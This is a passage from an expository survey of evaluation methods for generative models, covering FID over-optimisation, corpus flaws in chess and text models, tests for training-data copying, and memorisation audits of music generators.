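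Training can also change how a generator is used while the generator itself stays frozen. MAR-B builds an image from 256 patches, normally in a random order. In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to choose the order. The network's reward for each finished image was the rate at which the FID would fall if that image made up slightly more of the generated set. The network tried eight orders from the same starting noise and became more likely to repeat choices that led to above-average rewards.

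The FID fell 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78. The average ratio over the five networks in FDr⁶ other than Inception-v3 fell 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28. The researchers also tested a random order in which the generator erased patches 32 times and filled them in again later. That gave a better average ratio than the learned order (12.82) but a worse FID (3.80).

Erbach and colleagues included the five-network score to check for this kind of gaming, and they take its improvement as a sign that over-optimisation does not explain all of their gains. This reading is fair because none of the reported averages got worse. Percentage changes from different networks are also hard to compare, since the same improvement may change some networks' scores less than others. But the reversal in ranking does not depend on comparing percentages, and it suggests that much of the FID gain was specific to Inception-v3.

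The network that chose the order could see the random noise from which the generator would make each patch, so it had some information about the result in advance. When the researchers gave it unrelated noise instead, the FID returned to 4.09. The gain may therefore have come partly from selecting favourable outcomes, somewhat as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did with finished images. But the network had only been trained with the matching noise, so the test does not show whether it could have learned a useful order without it.

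### When optimisation improved the images

Training on a distance can also produce images that people prefer. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports a human study of generators trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, they compared two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or called a tie.

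Participants preferred the trained version to the original in all three families of generator tested. The trained versions ran the network only once per image, even where the original had needed many steps. When participants compared generated images with real photographs, they preferred the photographs even to images from the largest pMF model, which did best of the three generators tested. That model had an FID of 0.77, less than half the photographs' 1.68. Its FDr⁶, which uses six embeddings, was 1.89, worse than the photographs' score and consistent with the participants' preference.

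Nine images are too few to show whether a generator has lost variety, but the paper also reports recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Recall for the largest pMF model rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the validation photographs, so there was no sign that the model gained fidelity by producing a narrower range of images. The study supports training on several embeddings, but it did not include generators trained on Inception-v3 alone, so it does not test how people would have judged the generators with the lowest FIDs.

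The choice of reference set also affects what counts as an improvement during training. The researchers applied FD-loss to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that generates images from text. When the reference set was three million web photographs, the model's images tended to look photographic. The researchers also tried 60,000 pictures made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, many of which resembled illustrations, and the model's images took on that style instead. The evidence is a set of sample images, without a score or a vote, but the result is what one would expect from the method.

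### A network that changes during training

Adding more fixed networks leaves fewer flaws undetected, but a generator may still find one that they all miss. The remedy in *AdvFD* keeps the three fixed networks (SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE) and adds a fourth, a copy of Inception-v3 that continues to learn. Training alternates between two steps:

1. All four networks stay fixed while the generator changes to reduce the distances they measure.
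2. The generator stays fixed while the fourth network changes to increase the distance between its embeddings of real and generated images.

The second step looks for differences that remain, and the next adjustment of the generator reduces them. This is the same kind of contest as in a GAN, except that the fourth network compares sets of images by their means and covariances instead of scoring images one by one.

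The fourth network could raise the distance without detecting any new difference between real and generated images, just by making all its feature values larger. In the earlier example, doubling every feature value gives means of 10 and 8 and standard deviations of 4 and 2, which raises the distance from 2 to 8. The researchers prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with one another. In the example, the generated features then have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the distance is 0.5 whether or not the network doubles its feature values.

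The researchers tested the generators on FDr⁶ and on the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which they had not used in training. The results for JiT-B were as follows.

| Training method | FID | FDr⁶ | Average of three held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with three fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| With a fourth network, also fixed | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
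| With a fourth network that learns, without rescaling | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| With a fourth network that learns, with rescaling | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The second row used as much computing time as the full method, so extra training time does not explain the improvement. The third row shows that an additional network helped only when it could learn. The researchers also tried DMD, an existing technique that adds a different kind of learned critic. DMD lowered the held-out average to 6.75, most of the way to 6.03, but raised the FID to 1.77.

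The JiT generators benefited more than the pMF ones. The held-out average fell from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L and from 4.44 to 2.93 for JiT-H. For the largest pMF model it fell only from 2.69 to 2.50, and for pMF-B it stayed at 4.49. The best of these results, 2.50, is still two and a half times the value for real photographs.

The three held-out networks may also have influenced the design. The researchers compared several starting points for the fourth network and several weights for its part of the loss, and for JiT-B they used the combination with the best held-out average. The average is therefore a somewhat less independent test, although the larger JiT generators improved too much for this choice to be a likely explanation.

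The fourth network is not guaranteed to find every difference between real and generated images. A sufficiently flexible network could, in principle, turn any such difference into a difference between average embeddings, but this one starts from Inception-v3, changes in small steps, and updates only once for every two generator updates. Flaws that it does not easily detect can therefore persist, including any that the three held-out networks also miss. The researchers publish sample images with cleaner textures and fewer artifacts but no human ratings, and all their tests used ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels.

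## Corpora that fall short of the goal

Even a distance that detected every difference between real and generated items would use the corpus as the standard. Online chess games contain blunders, web pages repeat myths, and some clips in MusicCaps, a common reference set for music, are low quality. A model that matches the corpus perfectly reproduces these flaws in their original proportions, and a model that leaves them out gets a worse score.

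### Penalised for being better

Suppose experts could rate every item on one scale of quality, and the corpus has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 is better and more consistent than the corpus. Its distance from the corpus, by the one-feature version of the Fréchet formula, is (8 − 5)² + (1 − 2)² = 10. An exact imitator gets 0. A third generator, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, gets (3 − 5)² + (1 − 2)² = 5, so the distance ranks a poor generator ahead of a good one. This happens because squaring the difference between the means removes its sign, which shows which set is better.

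Held-out loss also penalizes a model for making fewer mistakes than its corpus. Suppose 10% of the moves in a corpus of chess games are blunders, and a model gives blunders a total probability of 1% but otherwise keeps the corpus's proportions. Its loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14 nats per move. If the model gave blunders zero probability, its loss would be infinite.

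Real embeddings have no single axis for quality, so the size of the penalty depends on how their features vary with quality. The penalty matters little while a generator is worse than its corpus in every respect, because moving towards the corpus improves it. It starts to matter when the generator becomes better than the corpus in some respect, or when the reference set was never a good example of what the developer wanted.

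### More steps, higher quality scores, worse FID

*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings, from 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally raised the images' scores from ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences. But with more steps, the FID got worse when the reference set was COCO, ImageNet or Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. It improved with two sets of portraits and hardly changed with MJHQ-30K, a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney.

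The paper links these differences to how tightly the reference embeddings cluster. In its statistical model, clustering explains 71% of the variation between sets in how FID responds to extra steps. Six sets are a small sample for that inference, and two of them contain only faces. By the paper's measure, MJHQ-30K is less tightly clustered than COCO, yet its FID stayed nearly level while COCO's rose.

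In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) look for the part of the embedding where the distance grows. They call a change a "sign reversal" when it raises both the quality of individual samples and the Fréchet distance. One example is the number of steps, and another is guidance, a setting that makes the generator follow its prompt more closely. Stronger guidance raised ImageReward scores but worsened FID on COCO.

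### Splitting the distance into directions

The cheapest way to move the real bell-shaped cloud onto the generated one takes each point x to a point T(x), and the Fréchet distance is the average squared length of these moves. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a move is the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions. Lee and Kim therefore define the part of the distance that lies along a direction w, a vector of length 1, as

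FD(w) = average of [w · (x − T(x))]²

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these parts add up to the Fréchet distance. Suppose the items in the earlier example also vary in brightness, independently of quality. Brightness has the same mean in both sets, but its standard deviation is 2 in the corpus and 1 in the generated items. This raises the distance from 10 to 11, and the quality direction accounts for 91% of it.

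Lee and Kim choose the first direction to account for as much of the distance as possible, the second to account for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. With 50 steps, Stable Diffusion's FID on COCO was 14.6. The first of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%.

These directions have no names, so the researchers listed 24 photographic concepts, each with a pair of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to rank the COCO photographs from one description to the other. For each concept, they took the difference between the average Inception-v3 embeddings of the top and bottom 10% as its direction. They then looked for the mixture of concepts that best reproduced each of the main directions. Simplicity of composition dominated the first main direction. On average, the generated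 images lay 0.69 standard deviations further towards the simple end than the COCO photographs.

The researchers then kept the directions fixed and compared all eight step settings. Between 15 and 50 steps, the gap along the first direction widened from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations, and that direction accounted for two thirds of the net rise in FID. The first 440 or so directions together added 1.62 times the net rise, and small decreases along the rest offset the extra 0.62, so the first direction's share of the increase before those decreases was about 41%. The first direction's name is also approximate, since a direction built from the simplicity concept alone accounted for 39% of the net rise.

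Lee and Kim repeated the analysis with the other five reference sets. Extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction each time. It moved further from the average COCO photograph but closer to the average portrait, so the same change to the generator worsened one FID and improved another. With MJHQ-30K, the images also moved away from the reference set, but decreases along many other directions cancelled the effect. This cancellation explains the level FID better than clustering does.

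COCO's cluttered scenes are not bad photographs, and for someone who wants a generator of everyday scenes, the drift towards simple compositions is a fault that FID correctly penalises. ImageReward is also a learned proxy, and it may give simple pictures higher scores for reasons that have little to do with quality. Neither paper includes human ratings of the images. Independent evidence suggests that the extra steps helped, since they reduce the numerical error in each image, and human raters preferred the full version of Muse in the similar experiment by Jayasumana and colleagues. But the disagreement between FID and ImageReward doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

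In another of Lee and Kim's cases, the distance corrects a quality score. Protein designers often judge a generated structure by whether software can find a chain of amino acids that folds into it. A generator can do well on this test by producing mostly helices, which fold easily, and neglecting beta sheets, the other common building block. Other researchers introduced Protein FID, a Fréchet distance between protein embeddings, to detect this narrowing. Lee and Kim applied it to structures from the generator La-Proteina, 58% of which contained no beta sheet. Only 5.5% of the distance lay along the direction from helices to sheets, while about 66% lay along a direction towards unusually regular structures. Protein FID therefore detected that the set was unlike real proteins mainly through its unusual regularity rather than its shortage of sheets.

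### Predicting moves and winning games

In chess, results against opponents measure strength without reference to how other people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a program built to predict the move a person would make, whether or not it was good. Maia used the network design of AlphaZero, which had become superhuman by playing against itself, but was trained on human games from the website Lichess. There were nine versions, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. The average rating on Lichess was 1525.

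The test used 10,000 other games from each band. After removing the openings and moves made in a rush, the researchers had about 500,000 positions per band. They counted how often a program chose the move the human had played.

| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia | 46–53% |
| Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero | up to 46% |
| Stockfish, then world computer champion | 33–41% |

The Maia model trained on 1100-rated players therefore scored higher than Stockfish, which plays far better. Strong engines depend on looking ahead through possible replies, but doing so made Maia's predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

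Maia's predictions include people's mistakes. When a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, had considered that weaker players might just make more random errors. Random errors would be unpredictable, so the group concluded from Maia's results that an "1100-rated style" exists.

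Each version of Maia plays better than the people it learned from. Lichess has listed the version trained on 1100-rated players at 1582 in slow games and 1459 in fast games. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares it to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, so it never makes a mistake that only a few players would make.

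### Outplaying the players in the corpus

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain this effect mathematically in *Transcendence*. They assume that every position is equally likely to come from any of the players. A perfectly trained model then learns the average of the players' move probabilities. If it draws its moves from that average, its expected result is the average of the players' expected results, so it cannot outperform the best player. Lowering the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely moves, turns the average into something like a majority vote.

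A model that always chooses the most likely move can remove players' scattered errors but make their shared errors more frequent. Suppose each of ten players finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random. A model that samples from their average also finds the best move 40% of the time. One that always chooses the most likely move finds it every time, because each bad move has a probability of only 10%. But if the players all make the same mistake 60% of the time, the second model makes it every time.

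To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games written out as text. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models had no access to a board or the rules. Each played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

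At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player in their training games. They did not do so at a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. The first model chose Stockfish's best move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature and 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions.

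The third model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those games were less varied, so the vote had less scattered error to remove. They found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. But none of the models got far beyond a rating of 1500, so a limit on what a small network can learn from text alone would explain the result equally well.

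Training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit human moves at a temperature of 1, but the model plays best at 0.001. At that setting it puts almost all its probability on a single move, so its loss on human games would be enormous. Move-matching accuracy, another measure of resemblance, would instead improve at the low temperature, because the likeliest move is the best guess at what a person will play. In the ten-player example, always choosing the likeliest move matches 40% of the players' moves, while drawing from the average matches only 22%.

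Low temperature helps in chess because a position often has one best move, which many players find. Zhang and colleagues found that it also improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, which have a right answer too. It is less promising for music or stories, since Holtzman and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 show that the most likely continuation of a text can be a repeating loop. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence that low temperature removes errors, not that a model can find ideas beyond a human expert's.

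Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They test all three with simulated experts who know different things, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model do so.

Choosing better training examples is a more direct approach. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) uses one network design for both imitating humans and playing strongly. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2, on the same test. The same design, trained on games that the Leela engine had played against itself, raised Leela's strength by over 100 rating points.

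A model that imitates weak players may also detect more than its moves suggest. Maia-2 is a single chess network that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal state detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with an average accuracy of about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting, so the network still encoded the threats that it failed to act on.

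Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters, to choose the best move. They trained a separate copy of the layer for each concept, using positions that involved it. With the rating set below 1200, average accuracy on new positions involving the same concept rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The choice of positions favoured this result, because Maia-2 could already solve all of them at its highest rating setting. Each layer's gain was also much smaller on positions that involved other concepts. Still, the experiment shows that weak play can come from how a model has learned to use its knowledge, and a score based on its moves would not distinguish this from a lack of knowledge.

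### Common misconceptions in text

Majority voting is least useful when most people are wrong in the same way. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a set of questions to measure "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because people often give them. It found that the large models of the time, when given no worked examples, were much less truthful than humans. It also concluded that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem. One would expect this from training on likelihood, since a larger model can fit everything in its corpus more closely, including the errors.

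Suppose 70% of the texts about knuckle cracking claim that it causes arthritis, and 30% correctly deny it. A model that gives the right answer 95% of the time has a KL divergence from these texts of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5 nats, while a model that repeats the myth 70% of the time has a divergence of 0. Lowering the second model's temperature to zero would make it repeat the myth every time.

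The 2021 results are poor evidence of how often current chatbots repeat misconceptions. Developers now usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text, often on human judgments of its answers. This gives it a target other than resemblance, so a true answer can earn a reward even if it is rare in the corpus. The people judging may believe the same myths, however, so this training does not guarantee truth. *TruthfulQA* also warns that a model can score well on its general questions and still be untruthful in a specialised field.

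### When resemblance is the goal

For some purposes, a model should reproduce its corpus rather than improve on it. Someone who wants to finish a fragment in Bach's style needs a model that keeps Bach's habits, including the move from dominant to subdominant that textbook rules forbid. A model that corrected this move would be less useful, and a metric based on distance from Bach's other works would rightly penalize the correction.

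Imitation is also useful to chess players. A program that makes human mistakes is a better practice opponent than one that wins every game, and it can show learners which of their errors are typical of their level. Monroe and colleagues also want to model how players change as they improve. Other researchers imitate individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling personal style in chess, retraining Maia on one player's games raised its accuracy by four or five percentage points but took at least 5,000 games. A later method needed only about 20 games.

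Matching the overall statistics may not be enough even for these purposes. Chess websites often limit how far Stockfish looks ahead so that people can beat it, which can give it a human-like record of wins and losses without human-like moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 such versions, and every one predicted the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. Maia's moves are much more human-like, but it tends to play above its level, which is a defect if the aim is to simulate one 1100-rated player. Sampling moves from its predicted probabilities would restore some of the mistakes that the vote removes.

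Simulated students have to meet a stricter standard than giving the right number of wrong answers, because teachers and researchers use them to estimate what a real student knows. Jiao and colleagues point out that a model can make a beginner's errors while drawing on knowledge that no beginner has, as Maia-2 did at its lowest setting. A lesson that helps such a model might rely on that hidden knowledge, in which case it would fail with a real beginner.

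## Copying the training data

A model could match its corpus perfectly by storing every item and outputting them at random. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) call such a model a "copycat". If the reference set is the training set, as it usually is for FID, the copycat's outputs have the same mean and covariance as the reference images, so its FID is 0. Even when the reference set was held-out images, the copycat got a better FID on CIFAR10 than the best generators of the time. Training and held-out images come from the same source, so they differ only by chance, while a real generator's images also have faults that the generator introduces.

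A model that only copies its training data has infinite loss on new items, so held-out likelihood detects it. But held-out likelihood misses a model that copies most of the time, like the mixture of stored images and a good model that Theis and colleagues described. Comparing such a model's loss on training items with its loss on held-out items would reveal the copying, since the stored items would be far more probable. Many generators don't provide exact probabilities, however, so researchers have to look for copying in the samples.

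*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) examines which sample-based scores respond to copying. The generator in its experiment placed a small bell curve on each training point in a two-dimensional dataset shaped like two crescents. Narrowing the curves brought the generated samples closer and closer to copies of the training points. The Fréchet distance, precision and recall, and a comparison of how many points fell in each cluster all barely changed as the curves narrowed below the best-fitting width. These scores compare how two sets of points are spread out, and a random draw from the training set is spread out like the training set.

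### Comparing distances to the nearest neighbour

An older test mixes equal numbers of training and generated items and classifies each one as real or generated according to the label of its nearest neighbour. For a perfect generator, the classifications are right half the time. If a generator has reproduced the whole training set, every item's nearest neighbour is its copy or its original, which has the opposite label, so every classification is wrong. But researchers often can't generate as many items as a large training set contains, so they use only part of that set. The comparison then leaves out most of the originals that were copied. In Meehan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the generators that copied most got the scores closest to the ideal.

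Their own test adds a third set, of held-out items, to show how close to the training data a new item ought to be.

1. Embed the training, held-out and generated items.
2. For each held-out and each generated item, find the distance to its nearest training item.
3. Pair every generated item with every held-out item, and count the pairs in which the generated one is farther from the training data. For a perfect generator, this is about half of them.
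4. Convert the count into standard deviations from that half. A clearly negative result indicates copying, and a clearly positive one indicates that the model fits the data poorly.

Suppose four held-out items are at distances of 3, 5, 6 and 8 from the training data, and four generated items are at 1, 2, 4 and 7. The generated item is farther away in 4 of the 16 pairs. That proportion is only 1.2 standard deviations below half with four items on each side, but it would be 3.8 standard deviations below with 40.

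A model may copy some kinds of item and produce others badly, and the two faults can cancel out in the test's overall result. Meehan and colleagues (2020) therefore divide the training data into clusters, run the test within each, and average the results. The faults can still cancel out within a cluster. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) gives constructed examples where the 2020 test misses the copying but a method that examines each training item separately detects it.

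Typical images tend to lie close to the training data even when the model hasn't copied them. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, on pictures of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. At nearly every setting, its images lay closer to the training images than held-out photographs did. But most of those settings sacrifice variety for typical images, so the closeness may not be due to copying. Smaller clusters might separate the two explanations, but with only 50 held-out photographs per category, the researchers could use just three clusters.

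Averaging also hides rare copies. When Jiralerspong and colleagues ran the test on 23 image generators, the result was positive for every one, which means no copying on average. But they also ranked samples from CIFAR10 generators by how likely they were to be copies, and found near-copies of training images from every generator they ranked. For two of these, PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, near-copies still appeared one percent of the way down the ranking.

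### Testing items one at a time

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, judge each output separately. They treat each output as either new or a training item with a little noise added, with a fixed probability of each. Authenticity is the share of outputs that are new. To estimate this share, they count an output as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training item than that item is to any other training item.

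The organisers of a 2020 competition to produce artificial intensive-care records judged the 16 entries by how well predictive models worked after training on the records. The winning entry simply added random noise to real patients' data. In a later evaluation, it also did well on precision and recall, but its authenticity score was among the lowest.

The estimate assumes that a genuinely new item will almost never be that close to a training item, which isn't true in general. Suppose training items lie at random along a line and a new one lands among them. Let a and b be the gaps on either side of it, and c the gap on the far side of its nearest neighbour. The test counts the new item as a copy unless c is the smallest of the three, which happens only a third of the time. A perfect generator would therefore have an authenticity of about 0.33. The figure is different in an embedding with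 many dimensions, but the score still needs to be compared with held-out data. Alaa and colleagues conclude from an authenticity of 0.4 that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, which is too strong a conclusion without that comparison.

*Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) reports that authenticity and a form of recall added up to nearly the same total for every model, so when one improved the other got worse. The paper advises against using them together. The trade-off makes sense because recall rises when a model produces something near each real item, while authenticity falls when it gets too near.

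### A likelihood built from samples

The feature likelihood divergence (FLD) of Jiralerspong and colleagues uses held-out likelihood again, this time for generators that provide only samples. It resembles the Parzen window estimate, except that each bell curve has its own width.

1. Embed all the items, for example with DINOv2.
2. Place a bell curve on each generated item.
3. Adjust the widths to make the training items as probable as possible.
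4. Compute how probable the held-out items are under these curves. Lower FLD is better, and an ideal generator gets 0.

If a generated item lies 0.001 from a training item, the third step shrinks its curve to about that width, because a narrow curve gives the training item a very high probability. That curve gives almost no probability to a held-out item half a unit away, so copies contribute little in the fourth step and the score gets worse. The researchers also subtract the FLD on held-out items from the FLD on training items. A negative gap means the generated set fits the training data better than it fits new data.

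In a comparison of the tests, copies of training images gradually replaced good CIFAR10 samples, with the same alteration, such as blurring or cropping, applied to both. The FLD gap detected the copying under every alteration, though less clearly under large ones. Meehan and colleagues' test failed under the largest alterations and otherwise needed a substantial proportion of copies to detect the copying. Authenticity fell as the proportion of copies rose, as it should, but it identified only some of them.

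The gap is more useful than the FLD score for finding copies, because FLD combines copying with quality and variety and is the least sensitive to copying of the three. Of six ImageNet generators, DiT-XL-2 had the best FLD, at 1.98, but also the most negative gap, at −0.99. A results table with only FLD scores would show the model that fits its training data most closely as the best.

### Copies in another key

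All these tests depend on the distance measure. A melody moved up a semitone still sounds like the same melody to a listener, but it may share no notes with the original. *MIDI-GPT* (2025), which describes a tool for composing with several instruments, compares piano rolls, grids that mark which of 128 pitches sound at each moment. It measures distance as the share of cells that differ. Two single-line melodies that never coincide differ in 2 of the 128 cells at each moment, or 1.6%. A copy transposed by a semitone can also differ by 1.6%, so this measure cannot distinguish it from an unrelated tune. The measure is adequate for finding nearly identical passages, which was its purpose in the paper.

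*A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) describes an earlier method that finds the longest passage a generated piece shares, note for note, with the training data. Changing a single note in the middle of a copied passage can halve the length of the match.

Yin (2022), in *New evaluation methods for automatic music generation*, uses a measure that allows for transposition. It treats each note as a point with a start time and a pitch, then shifts one excerpt in time and pitch until as many points as possible coincide with those of the other. The similarity is the number of matching points divided by the number in the larger excerpt. The points do not include the instrument, so a tune still matches its copy when a different instrument plays it.

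Small irregularities in timing can still reduce this score to nearly zero, even when the excerpts sound alike. Yin's second measure matches groups of three notes by their pitch intervals and the ratio of the times between them. It tolerates both these irregularities and changes in tempo.

### How much composers borrow

A bar from a Mozart string quartet matches a bar from a Haydn quartet in 15 of 19 notes, a similarity of 0.79 by Yin's first measure. Over two bars, the similarity falls to 18 out of 52, or 0.35. Short excerpts will often resemble something in a large corpus, and a rule against any resemblance would exclude even the Mozart passage. Yin's "originality report" therefore measures how much human composers borrow from one another, then compares a program with them.

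1. Set aside some complete pieces from the corpus and take excerpts from them. If the rest of a piece stayed in the corpus, any repeated theme would look like a copy.
2. For each excerpt, find the most similar passage in the remaining pieces. The originality score is 1 minus that similarity.
3. Calculate the mean score and a 95% confidence interval, which together form the baseline.
4. Score overlapping excerpts of the program's output against the corpus in the same way.

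Yin tested two programs. MAIA Markov picks each musical event according to what tends to follow the current one in its corpus, and adds a repeating structure taken from existing pieces. Music Transformer is a neural network from Google's Magenta project. MAIA Markov's originality stayed within the baseline interval, while Music Transformer's was below it and fell further as the network made more passes through its training data. Although Music Transformer copied more, its music did only about as well as MAIA Markov's in Yin's separate listening study.

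The finding agrees with a complaint that Yin quotes from a user of Music Transformer, who ran the program 20 times and reported that it was reproducing well-known classical melodies note by note. He wanted copying limited to six or eight consecutive notes. A member of the Magenta team replied that they had tried to reduce copying, but that there was no clear definition of "too similar". The baseline partly defines this by showing whether a program borrows more than composers do on average. However, a confidence interval for a mean does not measure how far a single excerpt may depart from that mean, and many excerpts by human composers could also fall outside the interval.

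*Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) also uses human music as its baseline. It finds the closest training match for each two-bar melody in the generated songs, in held-out songs, and in the output of simple programs written to copy. The generated songs matched the training data about as closely as the held-out songs did.

### Memorisation in audio generators

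Copying is harder to detect in recordings, because the same tune can have different instruments, voices and production. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure copying. It cites a study by Bralios and colleagues, who found that audio diffusion models memorise more when their training sets are smaller. In their tests, comparing embeddings detected copies less reliably than comparing spectrograms, which show a sound's energy at each frequency over time.

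*YuE* (2025) is one of the exceptions. Its developers gave the song generator 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics from training songs, which was likely to provoke copying. They compared 1,200 generated clips with 1,200 training clips, using a network designed to recognise cover versions, and examined the highest 1% of the similarity scores. These were well below the scores for known covers of the same song, and the paper concludes that YuE generates original content. But the comparison produced 1.44 million pairs, so the highest 1% contains 14,400. Even if every generated clip had copied its own source, those 1,200 pairs would make up only a twelfth of the scores examined. The result makes wholesale copying less likely, but it is weak evidence against occasional copying.

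Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, checked for copying by their generator, MixAudio, which produces single instrumental parts from recorded examples, without a text prompt. They tested 994 generated parts, half from the exact inputs used in training and half from held-out tracks. Four networks searched the training set for the closest match to each part. Three of the researchers then listened to all 171 parts that at least one network had flagged, without knowing which network had flagged them.

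The researchers confirmed 32 matches. In 31 of these, the catalogue contained the same recording twice, so a generated part that followed its input closely also matched the second copy. Listening can't show whether such a match came from the input or from memorized training data. In the remaining case, the model reproduced a different training recording. It did so again in all eight further attempts with the same inputs, but in none of eight attempts after the researchers removed the accompanying music from the input.

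One case in 994 is a low rate, but the true rate could be higher because nobody listened to parts that no network had flagged. The audit also left out bass, drums and vocals. Lyrics are a particular risk because other researchers have used them to make commercial generators reproduce training songs. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, replacing the lyrics with similar-sounding words can get past the filters meant to prevent this.

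The audit also tested the detection methods themselves, including two that earlier developers had used.

| Method | What it compares | Confirmed matches found, of 32 | Other parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | Composition | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | Composition | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP for audio | General sound | 1 | 55 |
| Test modelled on MusicLM's | Audio tokens | 1 | 33 |
| Test modelled on MusicGen's | Audio tokens | 0 | 4 |

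MERT, another general audio network, also missed most of the matches. CLAP and MERT mainly flagged unrelated parts with a similar timbre, which casts doubt on earlier reports that relied on such methods and found little copying. The comparison favours musicDNA somewhat, because Kim and colleagues developed it, judged the matches themselves, and counted only matches that musicDNA or one of the other three networks had flagged. The comparison also included no composition copied with a different timbre, so it does not show which method would find a re-orchestrated tune.

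At least nine of the duplicate recordings involved inputs from tracks that were supposed to be held out, so recordings from those tracks were also in the training set. In a test like Meehan and colleagues', these leaks make held-out items look unusually close to the training data, so a model can copy more before the test detects it.

### When a match matters

In July 2026 a Munich court ruled against the song generator Suno in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for composers. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the court found that Suno's models had memorised six musical works and infringed copyright by reproducing them in their outputs. The judgment is not yet final.

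Most similarities are less serious. Yin points out that failed or overturned plagiarism claims show that it matters how distinctive the shared material is. Two melodies may have the same contour and begin and end on the same notes of the scale, but many other melodies may share those features too. Plagiarism claims based on drum beats alone have rarely succeeded, since there are fewer possible beats to choose from.

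A similarity score could allow for this by giving less weight to patterns that are common throughout the corpus. Kim and colleagues instead asked three listeners, all from the same research team, whether reusing the shared material in one's own music would raise a concern about plagiarism. The listeners had a separate category for commonplace material such as stock chord progressions, and they placed 10 of the 60 parts that CLEWS flagged in it. The three chose the same category for 84% of the matches they heard.

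## Statistics of notes and rhythms in generated music

Many music generators write notes instead of producing sound. Their output is symbolic music, a list of notes that gives the pitch, starting time and length of each one. In MIDI, the usual file format, pitches run from 0 to 127 and middle C is 60. Researchers can count the contents of such a file exactly, so they don't need an embedding network, as they do for the Fréchet distance between recordings. They usually choose from a short list of features:

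- the pitch-class histogram, which gives the share of notes on each of the 12 notes of the octave, whichever octave they are in
- the entropy of that histogram, which is 0 if a piece uses a single pitch class and 3.58 bits if it uses all 12 equally
- the intervals between successive notes, in semitones
- the lengths of the notes, and the time from the start of one to the start of the next
- the consistency of the rhythm from bar to bar

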